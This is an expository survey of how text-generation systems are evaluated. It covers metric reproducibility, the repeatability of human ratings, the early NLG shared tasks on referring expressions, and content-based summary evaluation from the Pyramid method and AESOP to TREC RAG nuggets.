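Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) is a systematic review of more than two thousand papers that report ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and many used packages with bugs that produce wrong scores. Since few papers cite their software, readers usually can't tell which published scores are wrong.

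Summarisation is especially exposed because it relies so heavily on ROUGE. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) report in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main language-processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. Most reported F1 scores for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. This practice has no empirical basis, since the DUC evaluations had relied on recall and a partly different set of variants from 2005. Gehrmann and colleagues advise researchers to recompute the scores of earlier systems instead of copying them, and to combine metrics of at least two kinds.

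Newer metrics have settings too. BERTScore results depend on which network supplies the vectors, which layer they come from, whether the scores are rescaled, and which software versions are used. The BERTScore software therefore prints a code that records these settings, much like SacreBLEU's signature. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) is one paper that includes this code.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, checked whether researchers had taken up such practices. They read all 110 papers from the 2023 main track of the International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG) and the 2023 generation track of ACL, the largest language-processing conference. Of these, 102 evaluated a generation system and 98 used automatic metrics. The metrics appeared under 283 different names. For 66.2% of the metrics at INLG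 and 57.3% at ACL, the authors gave no details of the implementation, not even a link. Among papers that used BLEU, the figure was 63.6%, five years after Post's program came out. Reporting has improved somewhat in translation, but in text generation more broadly this information was still usually missing. The percentages are approximate. In a trial on four papers, the annotators agreed only moderately on this question, and they then simplified it.

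Authors explained their choice of metric even less often. They gave no reason for 76.9% of metric uses, and for another 10.3% they only cited earlier work that used the same metric. Most of the 53 papers with both automatic and human evaluation did not examine whether the two agreed. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors state what each metric is meant to measure, drop metrics that fail to correlate with human judgement or move them to an appendix, and discuss disagreements between metrics and raters. They also ask authors to report the library, its version, the tokeniser and the preprocessing. Publishing the system outputs would help most in the long run, because other researchers could then rescore them with any later metric.

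### Repeating human evaluations

A fixed version string makes a metric repeatable, but the human ratings that researchers use to validate it are harder to repeat. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of human evaluations in natural language processing can be repeated from public information alone.

Papers still report few details of their human evaluations. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used human evaluations of longer generated texts, excluding translation. Nearly all named the criteria, but only about half included the guidelines for raters. The median evaluation had three raters and 170 texts. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how well the raters agreed. Only 9% reported any statistical measure of confidence, and none used a power analysis, which calculates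 beforehand how many ratings an experiment needs. The reporting figures overstate how complete the papers were, because Mei and colleagues counted any information on a point, however incomplete.

Belz and other researchers set up a series of shared tasks to find out what happens when someone repeats such an evaluation. ReproGen ran in 2021 and 2022, and ReproNLP ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams could repeat any published evaluation or choose from a prepared list. The list came from ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories repeat selected experiments with materials from the original authors, without contacting each other. In 2023 the laboratories tried to match every detail of the original. The organisers later gave this up as infeasible and argued that a sound experiment should be robust to small differences.

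Before collecting ratings, each team fills in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS). This form records details such as the number of raters, the answers they can choose from, and whether they score texts one at a time or compare them. It also classifies the criterion being rated, in a similar way to the QCET taxonomy. The team then runs the experiment as described.

To express how close the new scores are to the old ones, the organisers use a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark from another field that has adopted the measure, gives the formula:

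$$\mathrm{CV}^* = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\Big)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

Here *n* is the number of scores for the same system (one from the original study and one from each repeat), *m* is their mean and *s*\* is an unbiased estimate of their standard deviation. The ReproNLP tables give CV\* as a percentage and shift every rating scale to start at 0. For example, one system's mean readability on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. Shifted down by one, the scores are 3.71 and 2.85, and CV\* is 26.1. With only two scores, CV\* is almost exactly their difference divided by their mean, here 0.86/3.28. The same difference near the bottom of the scale would give a much higher CV\*, so it allows only rough comparisons between experiments.

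Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. For comparison, *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) gives typical values of under 10% for enzyme assays and 20–50% for tests on cells or living animals. The organisers also compute correlations between the old and new system scores, and count how many pairs of systems stay in the same order. In 2025, eight repeats covered six original experiments:

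| What the raters judged | Raters (original / repeats) | Mean CV\* | Pairs of systems in the same order as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
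| Overall quality of summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The readability scores fell for all three systems, but their ranking stayed the same. This is a good outcome for validating a metric, since a general shift in scores doesn't affect a correlation. The results for the restyled sentences are more worrying, because the system that scored highest in the original evaluation (90 out of 100) scored lowest in the repeat (46).

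Belz and colleagues list 26 experiments from the three ReproNLP rounds. With CV\* cut-offs at exactly 10 and 30, eight have good reproducibility, thirteen medium and five poor. Three of the 26 experiments concern informativeness. Their CV\* was 1.1 when raters picked the best and worst of four summaries, 7.2 when they gave each text 0, 1 or 2, and 55.5 when they rated it from 1 to 5. The name of the criterion therefore gives little idea of how repeatable the ratings will be.

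Results seem to vary less when questions are simple and panels are larger. Of the nine experiments with a CV\* below 11, seven offered raters at most three possible answers. Experiments in which raters compared systems had an average CV\* of 16.4, against 23.1 where they scored each text separately. The two highest values, 84.8 and 149.7, came from asking raters to count contradicted facts and redundancies. These design features often occur together, and 26 experiments are too few to separate their effects.

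When a repeat contradicted the original study, the organisers for the first time gave several language models the raters' instructions. For the factual errors, the models' scores ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. For the restyled sentences, the models' scores didn't match either the original or the repeat well. This check can suggest which panel of raters was unusual, but it becomes circular if someone then uses the ratings that agreed with the models to validate language models as judges. Belz and colleagues expect the 2025 round to be the last.

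### How noisy ratings limit a metric's correlation

The experiment on definitions shows how this affects meta-evaluation. In the original, raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The Pearson correlation between the two sets is −0.33, so a metric that reproduced the first panel's results perfectly would correlate negatively with the second panel's.

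The general case follows from standard measurement theory. Suppose that each rating is the text's true quality plus a random error, and let *R*, the reliability, be the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from true quality. Two independent panels of the same kind then have an expected correlation of about *R* with each other. For a metric,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R}$$

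where $r_{\text{true}}$ is its correlation with true quality. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{R}$. If *R* is 0.36, a perfect metric reaches only 0.6, and one with a true correlation of 0.8 reaches 0.48. Averaging three raters per text would raise *R* to 0.63 and the ceiling to 0.79.

A metric that correlates at 0.7 with translation ratings and 0.5 with dialogue ratings is not necessarily worse at dialogue, because the dialogue ratings may be noisier. Comparing a metric across tasks requires knowing how reliable the ratings are in each, but about half the papers that Mei and colleagues read do not report even basic agreement between raters. The ceiling that noise puts on the correlation also holds only if the raters' errors are random. A metric trained on human ratings may learn biases that the raters share, such as a preference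 for long answers, and then correlate with the ratings more strongly than a perfect measure of quality would.

### How many ratings separate two systems

More ratings reduce random error, and von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, worked out how many an evaluation needs. In their model every text is either adequate or inadequate, and a system's quality α is the share of its texts that are adequate. An automatic metric also answers yes or no and is right with probability *a*. The share of texts that it approves is

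$$\alpha a + (1-\alpha)(1-a)$$

The measured difference between two systems in this share is their true difference multiplied by 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the proportion of ratings the metric gets right. For a metric that is right 70% of the time, the factor is 0.4, so a true difference of ten percentage points is measured as four. Detecting it as reliably as with error-free ratings takes about six times as many ratings (1/0.4²).

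| Error-free human ratings | Ratings by a 70% accurate metric | Smallest measurable difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.9 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 2.0 |

The table gives the number of ratings per system. Its last row shows that automatic ratings can replace about half of the human ones if researchers know how often the metric is wrong. By the same calculation, 170 human ratings per system, the median number of texts in Mei and colleagues' sample, can establish a difference of about ten points, which is more than most new systems gain over their predecessors.

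Even these figures are optimistic. They mark where an observed difference becomes statistically significant, but a true difference of that size would pass the test only about half the time. Raising that chance to the customary 80% takes roughly twice as many ratings. Von Däniken and colleagues also assume that human ratings are free of error, which the ReproNLP repeats contradict.

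## The first shared tasks: referring expressions, 2007–2010

In 2006 NLG had hardly any independently built systems that did the same job, so researchers had little to test a metric on. Translation and summarisation already had regular evaluations, but researchers who generated text from data mostly built a program for one application and tested it on that application's users. In *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT*, Belz and Kilgarriff (2006) described NLG as a shrinking field that was isolated from the rest of language processing and had never compared its techniques on the same tasks. In a position paper for Dale and White's *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2007), Belz could name two sets of comparable results from independently built systems, one for weather forecasts and one for regenerated newspaper sentences.

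### Whether to hold a shared task at all

In *GENEVAL*, Reiter and Belz (2006) proposed shared tasks mainly as a way to test evaluation methods. A large study of whether generated texts help their readers could take more than a year and cost over $100,000, whereas a small comparison with human-written texts took days. The comparison is worth using only if its results predict those of the larger study, and nobody had shown that they do. Reiter and Belz therefore wanted many teams to build systems for the same inputs. The organisers would evaluate every system with metrics, human ratings and tests of task performance, then correlate the results.

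They had tried this on a small scale with five systems that described wind in weather forecasts. Metrics like BLEU worked reasonably well for comparing statistical systems with each other, but less well for comparing them with systems built on hand-written knowledge. For the shared tasks they planned three collections of increasing difficulty: 3,000 weather statements of a sentence or two, 1,000 paragraph-long summaries of statistics, and 200 reports by nurses on babies in intensive care. For the nurses' reports, medical staff could read a generated text and choose a treatment, and the organisers would check whether the choice was right.

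Scott and Moore (2006), in *An NLG evaluation competition?*, answered with eight reasons for caution. The first was the lack of a gold standard. A competition needs a clearly defined input and a fully specified output, and they thought NLG could have both only if the organisers distorted the task until it was pointless. They also objected that NLG systems serve many purposes, such as drafting technical documents, captioning diagrams and answering in dialogue. Because a text's fitness for its purpose matters most, they saw little sense in comparing systems with different purposes.

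Inputs vary just as much. A program that reports on the stock market starts from prices, and researchers would have to agree on an input format for each domain. Scott and Moore did not expect agreement even on realisation, the last step, which turns a specification of content into sentences, because speech researchers would want the specification to include information for intonation that others would not need. Any format the organisers chose would also limit the theories that participants could test, so a shared task might narrow research.

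Their other reasons came from experience elsewhere. Translation researchers had begun to doubt BLEU. Communicator, an American programme, was supposed to give dialogue researchers interchangeable components but never did, and many thought the field had learned almost nothing from its expensive evaluation of nine systems. Other evaluation campaigns had cost millions of dollars, and NLG had no obvious funder.

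The two sides were closer on metrics than the titles of their papers suggest. Both doubted that similarity to a human text measures usefulness, and Reiter and Belz wanted to test whether it does. The argument from variety was harder to answer, because all three planned collections were data-to-text tasks.

### The Arlington workshop

The US National Science Foundation funded a two-day workshop on shared tasks in natural language generation, held in Arlington, Virginia, in April 2007. The organisers scheduled the cautious speakers for the first morning and those with proposals for that afternoon. Dale and White report in *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* that they polled the audience three times, asking people to rate anonymously from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that a shared task would be a good idea. In the morning, the audience split about evenly between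 strong supporters and the rest. Support fell slightly by midday and returned to near its starting level by evening. Some participants said they had changed their minds, so people had presumably moved in both directions.

On the second day the organisers gave up on consensus. They assumed that the supporters would go ahead anyway and that the sceptics were the best people to tell them what to consider. A group that included Scott drew up requirements for any NLG evaluation, under six headings:

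| Heading | What the organisers of an evaluation should make clear |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The hypothesis, and how testing it would advance the field |
| Scope | What the evaluation includes and excludes |
| Context | The inputs, and the circumstances in which the task applies |
| Methodology | Why they chose a metric, how to interpret it, and whether the gold standard suits the task |
| Outcome | What the results imply for the hypothesis, and their limits |
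| Cost | What an improvement costs, for example in speed or development time |

The group added that evaluating texts generated without a context would have little value. Three other groups worked on possible shared tasks in referring expressions, rewriting existing texts, and instructions in virtual worlds.

As a concession to the sceptics, the group on referring expressions planned an open category alongside the set task, in which researchers could use the data for any purpose and publish the results without competing. This was meant to prevent a shared task from making only a few research goals respectable. Few people used it. For the first event, Belz, Gatt and colleagues (2007), in *The Attribute Selection for Generation of Referring Expressions Challenge*, report 22 systems for the set task and one paper on evaluation methods, but mention no open entry. The next year's TUNA tasks attracted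 33 systems and one open entry.

### Choosing properties that single out an object

A referring expression is a phrase, such as "the red chair", that identifies a particular thing. Programs often produce one in two steps, first choosing the properties to mention and then putting them into words. The pilot event, the Attribute Selection for Generating Referring Expressions (ASGRE) Challenge, covered only the first step. Several groups were already working on this problem with similar inputs and outputs, which was unusual in NLG.

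A suitable collection, the TUNA corpus, also existed. People had typed descriptions of a marked object among pictures of furniture or of people, and researchers had labelled the properties each description mentioned. The challenge used 780 descriptions of single objects, each with a list of the properties of the target and of six other objects, known as distractors. Participants received 80% of the descriptions to develop their systems and had to produce property sets for the rest.

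Traditionally, researchers in this area had wanted a description to be unique, which means that it fits the target and none of the distractors. Many had also wanted it to be minimal, with no smaller set of properties doing the same. People often say more than necessary, so the organisers added a measure of similarity to the human description, the Dice score. Gatt and Belz, in *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, define it for a system's set *S* and a human's set *H* as

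$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|S \cap H|}{|S| + |H|}$$

Suppose a picture shows a large red chair, a large green chair and a small blue table. The target is the red chair, and a person described it as {chair, red, large}.

| System's choice | Dice | Identifies the red chair? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {chair, red} | (2 × 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.8 | Yes | No |
| {chair, large} | (2 × 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.8 | No, it fits both chairs | No |
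| {red} | (2 × 1)/(1 + 3) = 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

A reader can find the chair with {chair, red} as easily as with the human's description, but the score is only 0.8. The ambiguous {chair, large} scores just as high, because the formula takes no account of the distractors. (The 2007 results paper prints a different denominator, the size of the union of the two sets. This must be a slip, since it would give the first row a score of 4/3.)

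Six teams submitted the 22 systems. *The Attribute Selection for GRE Challenge* (Belz and Gatt, 2007) reports that 21 of them produced a unique description every time. Nearly every description was therefore informative in the sense used earlier, because it gave the reader all the necessary facts. The systems could differ only in which sufficient set of facts they chose and what else they mentioned.

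### Similarity scores and readers' performance

The organisers tested 15 of the systems on readers. In each of two experiments, 30 members of staff at Brighton University read descriptions and clicked on the picture they thought each one described. A simple program had turned the properties into words in the same way every time, so the wording could not favour any system. Each person completed 75 trials, giving 2,250 trials per experiment, or 150 per system.

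In the first experiment, part of the 2007 challenge, participants saw the description and the pictures together, and the experimenters measured the time until the participant clicked. In the second, participants read the description first and then called up the pictures, so the experimenters could time reading and identification separately. They also recorded errors in both experiments.

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) compared these results with intrinsic measures, which assess the text itself. The paper gives the total number of measures as 17 but describes 15: five of readers' performance, uniqueness, minimality, and eight of similarity to the human descriptions. Two of the eight, Dice and a variant called MASI, compare sets of properties. The other six compare wordings: BLEU, NIST (a relative of BLEU that gives rare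 n-grams more weight), two versions of ROUGE, and two measures based on edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other.

The similarity measures mostly agreed with one another. Dice had a correlation of 0.97 with MASI and 0.89 with BLEU. Reading time and identification time also agreed, at 0.80. Between the two groups of measures there was almost no significant relation:

| Similarity measure | Reading time | Identification time | Error rate |
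|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.12 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| NIST | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.36 |

Belz and Gatt correlated eight similarity measures with three measures of performance. If human-like descriptions helped readers, these correlations would be negative, with higher scores accompanying shorter times and fewer errors. Only one of the 24 correlations was significant, and it was positive. Descriptions from systems with better NIST scores took longer to read. About one correlation in 24 should reach significance by chance.

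Minimality was no better a guide to what helps readers. It correlated with Dice at −0.90, because people do not describe objects as briefly as possible. It correlated with identification time at 0.56, so readers tended to take longer to identify objects when systems produced more minimal descriptions. Gatt and Belz suggest that minimal descriptions often omit the object's type, which seldom distinguishes the target but may help people look for it.

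Belz and Gatt concluded that researchers should not rely on similarity to human texts without testing it on readers. For example, IS-FBN, a system from the University of Stuttgart, chose the properties with the highest Dice similarity to human descriptions of the same object in the corpus. It was best on seven of the eight similarity measures. But in the first experiment its readers were significantly slower than those of ten other systems, and in the second they were the slowest of all, both at reading and at finding the object.

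### How much fifteen systems can establish

Belz and Gatt call their result "unambiguous", but it is based on only 15 systems. With so few systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.5 would be missed about half the time. For Dice and identification time, the 95% confidence interval around −0.28 runs from about −0.69 to 0.27. The data are therefore compatible with both a fairly strong benefit of similarity and no benefit.

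Individual systems also have a large influence. Besides IS-FBN, the Stuttgart team submitted IS-FBS, which always looked for a smallest sufficient set and had by far the lowest Dice score. Belz and Gatt published the scores of every system, which makes it possible to recalculate the correlations without either one:

| Systems included | Dice and identification time | NIST and reading time |
|---|---|---|
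| All 15 | −0.28 | 0.54 |
| Without IS-FBN | −0.57 | 0.02 |
| Without IS-FBS | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Without both | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Leaving out one system turns the first correlation from moderately negative to moderately positive. The correlation between NIST and reading time disappears without IS-FBN. These figures don't support any general claim about how similarity relates to speed. But IS-FBN is still a good counterexample to the assumption that the most human-like system is the most useful one.

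The measurements of readers' performance were noisy too. In the second experiment the number of errors ranged from 2 to 11 in 150 trials, and the differences between systems were not significant in either experiment. No metric could be expected to predict them. Times looked more repeatable at first. Over the 14 systems that were the same in both experiments, the total time in the first had a correlation of 0.83 with the reading time in the second. Without IS-FBN, however, this falls to about 0.22. If that is roughly the reliability of the times for the remaining systems, even a perfect metric would have an expected correlation below 0.5 with them, and so would usually miss significance. (The estimate is rough because the two experiments did not time quite the same thing.)

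The task left little room for differences. Readers saw seven pictures and a description of five to eleven words, which was nearly always enough to identify the right picture. They had no preceding text to remember and no purpose beyond clicking on it. The organisers later wondered whether they had simplified the corpus too much. The challenge fell short of the Arlington requirement about context. It met the one about methodology better than most evaluations of the time, because its organisers tested their metrics on readers and published the unfavourable results.

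### From one challenge to a series

The next events added some of what the pilot had left out. In 2008, the TUNA tasks, named after the corpus, expanded from choosing properties to producing finished expressions. *The TUNA-REG Challenge 2009* (Gatt, Belz and Kow, 2009) evaluated six systems from four teams and included two sets of human-written expressions, which show how well people do on the same measures.

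The GREC tasks introduced context. Systems had to choose how to refer to the subject of a Wikipedia article each time it came up in the article's introduction, for instance by a full name, a shorter name or a pronoun. A good choice depends on what the reader has just read. In the first round, reported in *The GREC Challenge*, Belz, Kow and colleagues (2008) compared six systems from three teams, along with four baselines. They ran programs that identify which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, and measured how well those programs did, instead of testing readers. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but a program is a doubtful substitute for a reader. It would probably have no trouble with an article that repeats the full name in every sentence, which a person would find tedious.

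A third challenge, Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments (GIVE), used no reference text. Byron, Koller and colleagues had proposed it in their Arlington position paper. A person moves through a simulated three-dimensional space and tries to complete a task by following instructions that the system generates along the way. The software records whether the person succeeds and how long it takes, and a questionnaire can also collect the person's opinion. Participants could connect over the internet, which would make tests of task performance far cheaper than the studies that Reiter and Belz had priced.

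GIVE also makes context part of the problem. Stoia and colleagues had observed that human guides in such a setting avoid complicated referring expressions by first directing the other person to a place where a simple one is enough. A score for the expression alone would not reflect this, but completion time includes its effect. However, completion time depends on the route, the timing and the wording together, so it does not identify which part of a system made the difference.

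Byron and colleagues agreed with Scott and Moore that NLG is too diverse for a single competition. They called GIVE a challenge without a winner, and made no assumptions about how a system represents information internally. Moore herself helped write the workshop report's chapter on virtual worlds.

In 2009 the three sets of tasks came together as Generation Challenges, though each kept its own organisers and data. *Call for Papers* (Gatt, 2009) announced the following year's round, with a second GIVE challenge and new GREC tasks. Researchers could also propose future tasks, use existing data for a different problem, or submit new evaluation methods. The series did not impose a common metric, and its tasks used measures as different as Dice scores and completion times. It gave the field a regular place to organise such comparisons, and later hosted tasks on other kinds of text, including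 one on errors in basketball reports.

### Ratings and tasks in a later test

By the 2020s, researchers were mostly comparing referring expressions by asking people to rate whole texts. In 2022 Same and colleagues used this method to compare several programs on WebNLG, a collection of short texts written from database facts. Raters could hardly tell the neural systems' texts from those produced by a simple set of rules, or either from the human originals. In *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) suspected that the rating method was at fault. They took texts from the same study, in five versions each, and recruited 128 participants. Besides rating the texts, participants had to say whether an expression such as "the school" referred to a named entity, and suggest a better expression wherever they saw one.

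| Source of the expressions | Successful, familiar domains | Successful, new domains | Clarity (1–7) | Expressions rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 93.8% | 95.6% | 5.17 | 20.4% |
| Simple rules | 99.4% | 99.4% | 4.78 | 28.4% |
| Machine learning with linguistic features | 91.1% | 99.9% | 4.79 | 26.5% |
| First neural system | 93.2% | 66.3% | 4.49 | 27.3% |
| Second neural system | 90.2% | 71.3% | 4.40 | 30.9% |

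The human texts now received significantly better ratings than all four programs for clarity, grammaticality and coherence. The success rates also showed that the neural systems did badly on subjects outside their training data. Chen and colleagues think the ratings differed more clearly because the extra tasks made people look closely at the expressions. That is plausible, but the new study had no group that only gave ratings, and its raters were not the same people as in 2022.

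Successful reference did not guarantee a good text either. The rules had a higher success rate than the human writers because they mostly repeated full names, yet readers preferred the human texts. Across all texts, the number of expressions that participants confirmed as successful explained less than 1% of the variation in clarity ratings, while the number they rewrote explained about 8%. The success question was also easier than the one in the ASGRE experiments, since participants only had to confirm a name given in the question instead of finding the referent themselves.

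The rewrites are also relevant to Scott and Moore's first objection. Participants changed one in five of the human-written expressions, which a similarity metric would use as references. Some changes corrected mistakes or adjusted the style, and others reflected what readers knew about the world. Several participants replaced "Elizabeth II" with "Charles III", because the monarch had changed since the texts were written.

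## Summarisation: measuring how much content is conveyed

A program can check whether a referring expression identifies its object, but for a summary somebody first has to choose the facts that the reader needs (*N*). In its early years, DUC left this choice to one person, whose summary served as the standard. A judge estimated what percentage of the meaning of each clause in the standard was expressed in the machine's summary. Nenkova and Passonneau list the problems with this method in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. Judges who repeated a comparison agreed with their own earlier estimate only 82% of the time. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1, while some machine summaries reached 0.5. A good summary could fail because the person who wrote the standard had picked other facts.

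### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau's alternative, introduced in 2004, uses several human summaries of the same documents. Annotators identify content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause, and match them by meaning even when the wording differs. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, four people summarised articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four reported that two Libyans had been accused, so this unit has weight 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has weight 3. Few units occur in every summary and many occur in only one, so the units form a pyramid when arranged by weight, which gives the Pyramid method its name.

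An annotator then marks the units that a new summary contains. If it has *X* units, its score is

$$P = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of its units}}{\text{sum of the } X \text{ largest weights in the pyramid}}$$

A unit that no human writer mentioned has weight zero but still counts towards *X*.

Suppose four people summarise the article about the museum. All four say that it has reopened (weight 4), three say that entry is now free (weight 3) and two say that the repairs cost twice the budget (weight 2). Three other facts appear in one summary each (weight 1). A program writes "The museum has reopened after repairs that cost twice the budget". Its two facts have weights 4 and 2, for a total of 6. The highest possible total for two facts is 7, from the reopening and the free entry, so the score is 6/7.

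*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) adds a modified score. Its denominator is based on the average number of units in the human summaries, here 12/4 = 3, instead of the number in the summary under test. The denominator is therefore the total weight of the three highest-weighted units, 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

| Content of the summary | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|
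| Reopening, cost | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Reopening only | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Reopening, cost, a fact that no writer mentioned | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Reopening, free entry, cost | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

The original score works like precision, so a summary with a single well-chosen fact can get a perfect score. The modified score is closer to recall, so it better reflects how informative a summary is. It also saves work, because annotators don't have to divide up content that is missing from the pyramid.

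Both versions allow different summaries to be equally good. If a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3, a four-unit summary can reach the maximum in six ways, by including the two heaviest units and any two of the others.

The weights depend on who wrote the summaries. One summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid built from three other summaries but 0.52 against one built from nine. It left out, among other things, the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific, which had a fairly low weight in the smaller pyramid and a high weight in the larger one.

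To find out how many human summaries a pyramid needs, Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles. They treated score differences under 0.06 as negligible and checked how often a smaller pyramid and a nine-summary pyramid gave different results when used to compare two summaries. The error rate was 35% with one human summary, 14% with four and 10% with five. With four, the worse summary was practically never rated better, and they recommend using four or five. The test is somewhat lenient because the smaller pyramids were built from the same nine summaries that defined the right answer. Teufel and van Halteren used a stricter criterion, counting even tiny changes of rank, and concluded that 20 to 30 summaries were necessary.

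### Responsiveness, and how well ROUGE predicts it

DUC also collected a judgement that took less work, called responsiveness. An assessor reads the request and the summary, then scores from 1 to 5 how well the summary answers the request. In the later evaluations, this score covered both content and writing quality.

For DUC 2005, Nenkova and colleagues compared the measures on 25 systems and 20 topics. The two assessors' responsiveness scores correlated at 0.83 (system-level Pearson). ROUGE-2 correlated at 0.92 and 0.88 with the two assessors and at 0.90 with the modified Pyramid score. Nenkova and colleagues required a correlation above 0.95 for one measure to replace another, and concluded that ROUGE could not replace the manual scores. But if 0.83 is the reliability of one assessor, even a perfect metric would be expected to correlate with that assessor at only about 0.91, so ROUGE-2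 had almost no room to improve at system level.

Results differed for single topics. In the 2004 study, Nenkova and Passonneau ranked five human summaries of the same articles by the words they shared with up to five others. The average Spearman correlation between these rankings and the nine-writer pyramid was between 0.12 and 0.35.

### The AESOP task

Pyramids are laborious to build, so the next step was to predict their scores automatically. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran DUC, organised a shared task for this at DUC's successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). The task, Automatically Evaluating Summaries of Peers (AESOP), ran from 2009 to 2011.

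According to NIST's *TAC 2009 AESOP Task Guidelines* (2009), teams received the summaries from that year's summarisation task and had six days to return a score for each. NIST then correlated each metric's average scores per summariser with the modified Pyramid scores and with responsiveness, once for machine summaries alone and once with the human summaries included. A metric could use the human summaries as references, but never the one it was scoring.

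*Overview of TAC 2010 Summarization Track AESOP Task* (Owczarzak and Dang, 2010) reports on the second round, in which nine teams submitted 24 metrics to score summaries from 43 systems and eight people. NIST added three baselines: ROUGE-2, ROUGE-SU4 (which also counts word pairs with up to four words between them) and BE-HM, which matches pairs of grammatically related words. The ranges below cover both manual scores and two kinds of summary, initial ones and updates for readers who already know the earlier news. The last column covers initial summaries only and gives the number of human–machine pairs, out of 344, whose scores differed significantly under the metric. All 344 pairs differed significantly in Pyramid score.

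| Metric | Correlation, machines only | Correlation, humans included | Human–machine differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.86–0.92 | 219 |
| DemokritosGR2 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.94–0.98 | 344 |
| Univille1 | Outside the top ten | 0.96–0.97 | 344 |

(Owczarzak and Dang do not label the coefficient, but values this high are probably Pearson's.)

ROUGE-2 was among the best metrics on machine summaries. For initial summaries, it found 278 of the 318 significant differences between systems that the Pyramid scores showed, and it never reversed one. Adding the human summaries lowered its correlations because it did not score them far enough above the machine summaries. The average Pyramid score for initial summaries was 0.78 for humans and 0.30 for machines.

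Univille1 had the opposite profile. Human and machine summaries were so far apart that a metric can get a high Pearson correlation mainly by separating the two groups. That helps little if a developer wants to know which of two programs is better. DemokritosGR2 did well in both conditions, so one metric can both separate human from machine summaries and compare programs.

AESOP had previously tested only averages. NIST's *TAC 2011 AESOP Task Guidelines* (2011) added correlations for individual summaries and made readability a third target.

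ROUGE's high correlations were measured on the systems of that period. In 2021, SummEval (Fabbri et al.) re-tested it on 16 more recent systems, most of them neural. Experts and crowd workers rated the systems' summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Relevance, meaning the selection of important content, is the closest of these to a Pyramid score, and ROUGE correlated only moderately with the experts' ratings of it. Developers in 2021 could therefore no longer rely on the figures from 2010. The result doesn't prove that ROUGE had become worse, because SummEval had fewer systems than AESOP, used Kendall's τ and used ratings instead of counts of content units.

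### Nuggets at TREC

Counting facts has since returned in the evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and writes an answer with citations. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), another NIST series, has run a RAG track since 2024. It calls the facts nuggets, a term from its 2003 question-answering evaluation. A good answer must include the vital nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are welcome but not required. Pyramid weights come from the choices of several writers, whereas a single assessor or model decides which nuggets are vital.

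Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the automatic version. Several language models read the documents judged relevant and propose nuggets. GPT-4.1 merges the lists, then reads each answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is strict vital recall:

$$\text{strict vital recall} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

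In one example, a user asks about the influence of sport on society. The sample list has three vital nuggets, on unequal pay for athletes, national pride and business interests. An answer that fully supports the first and partly supports the others scores 1/3. In other versions of the procedure, NIST assessors edit the generated nuggets, and in some they also do the matching.

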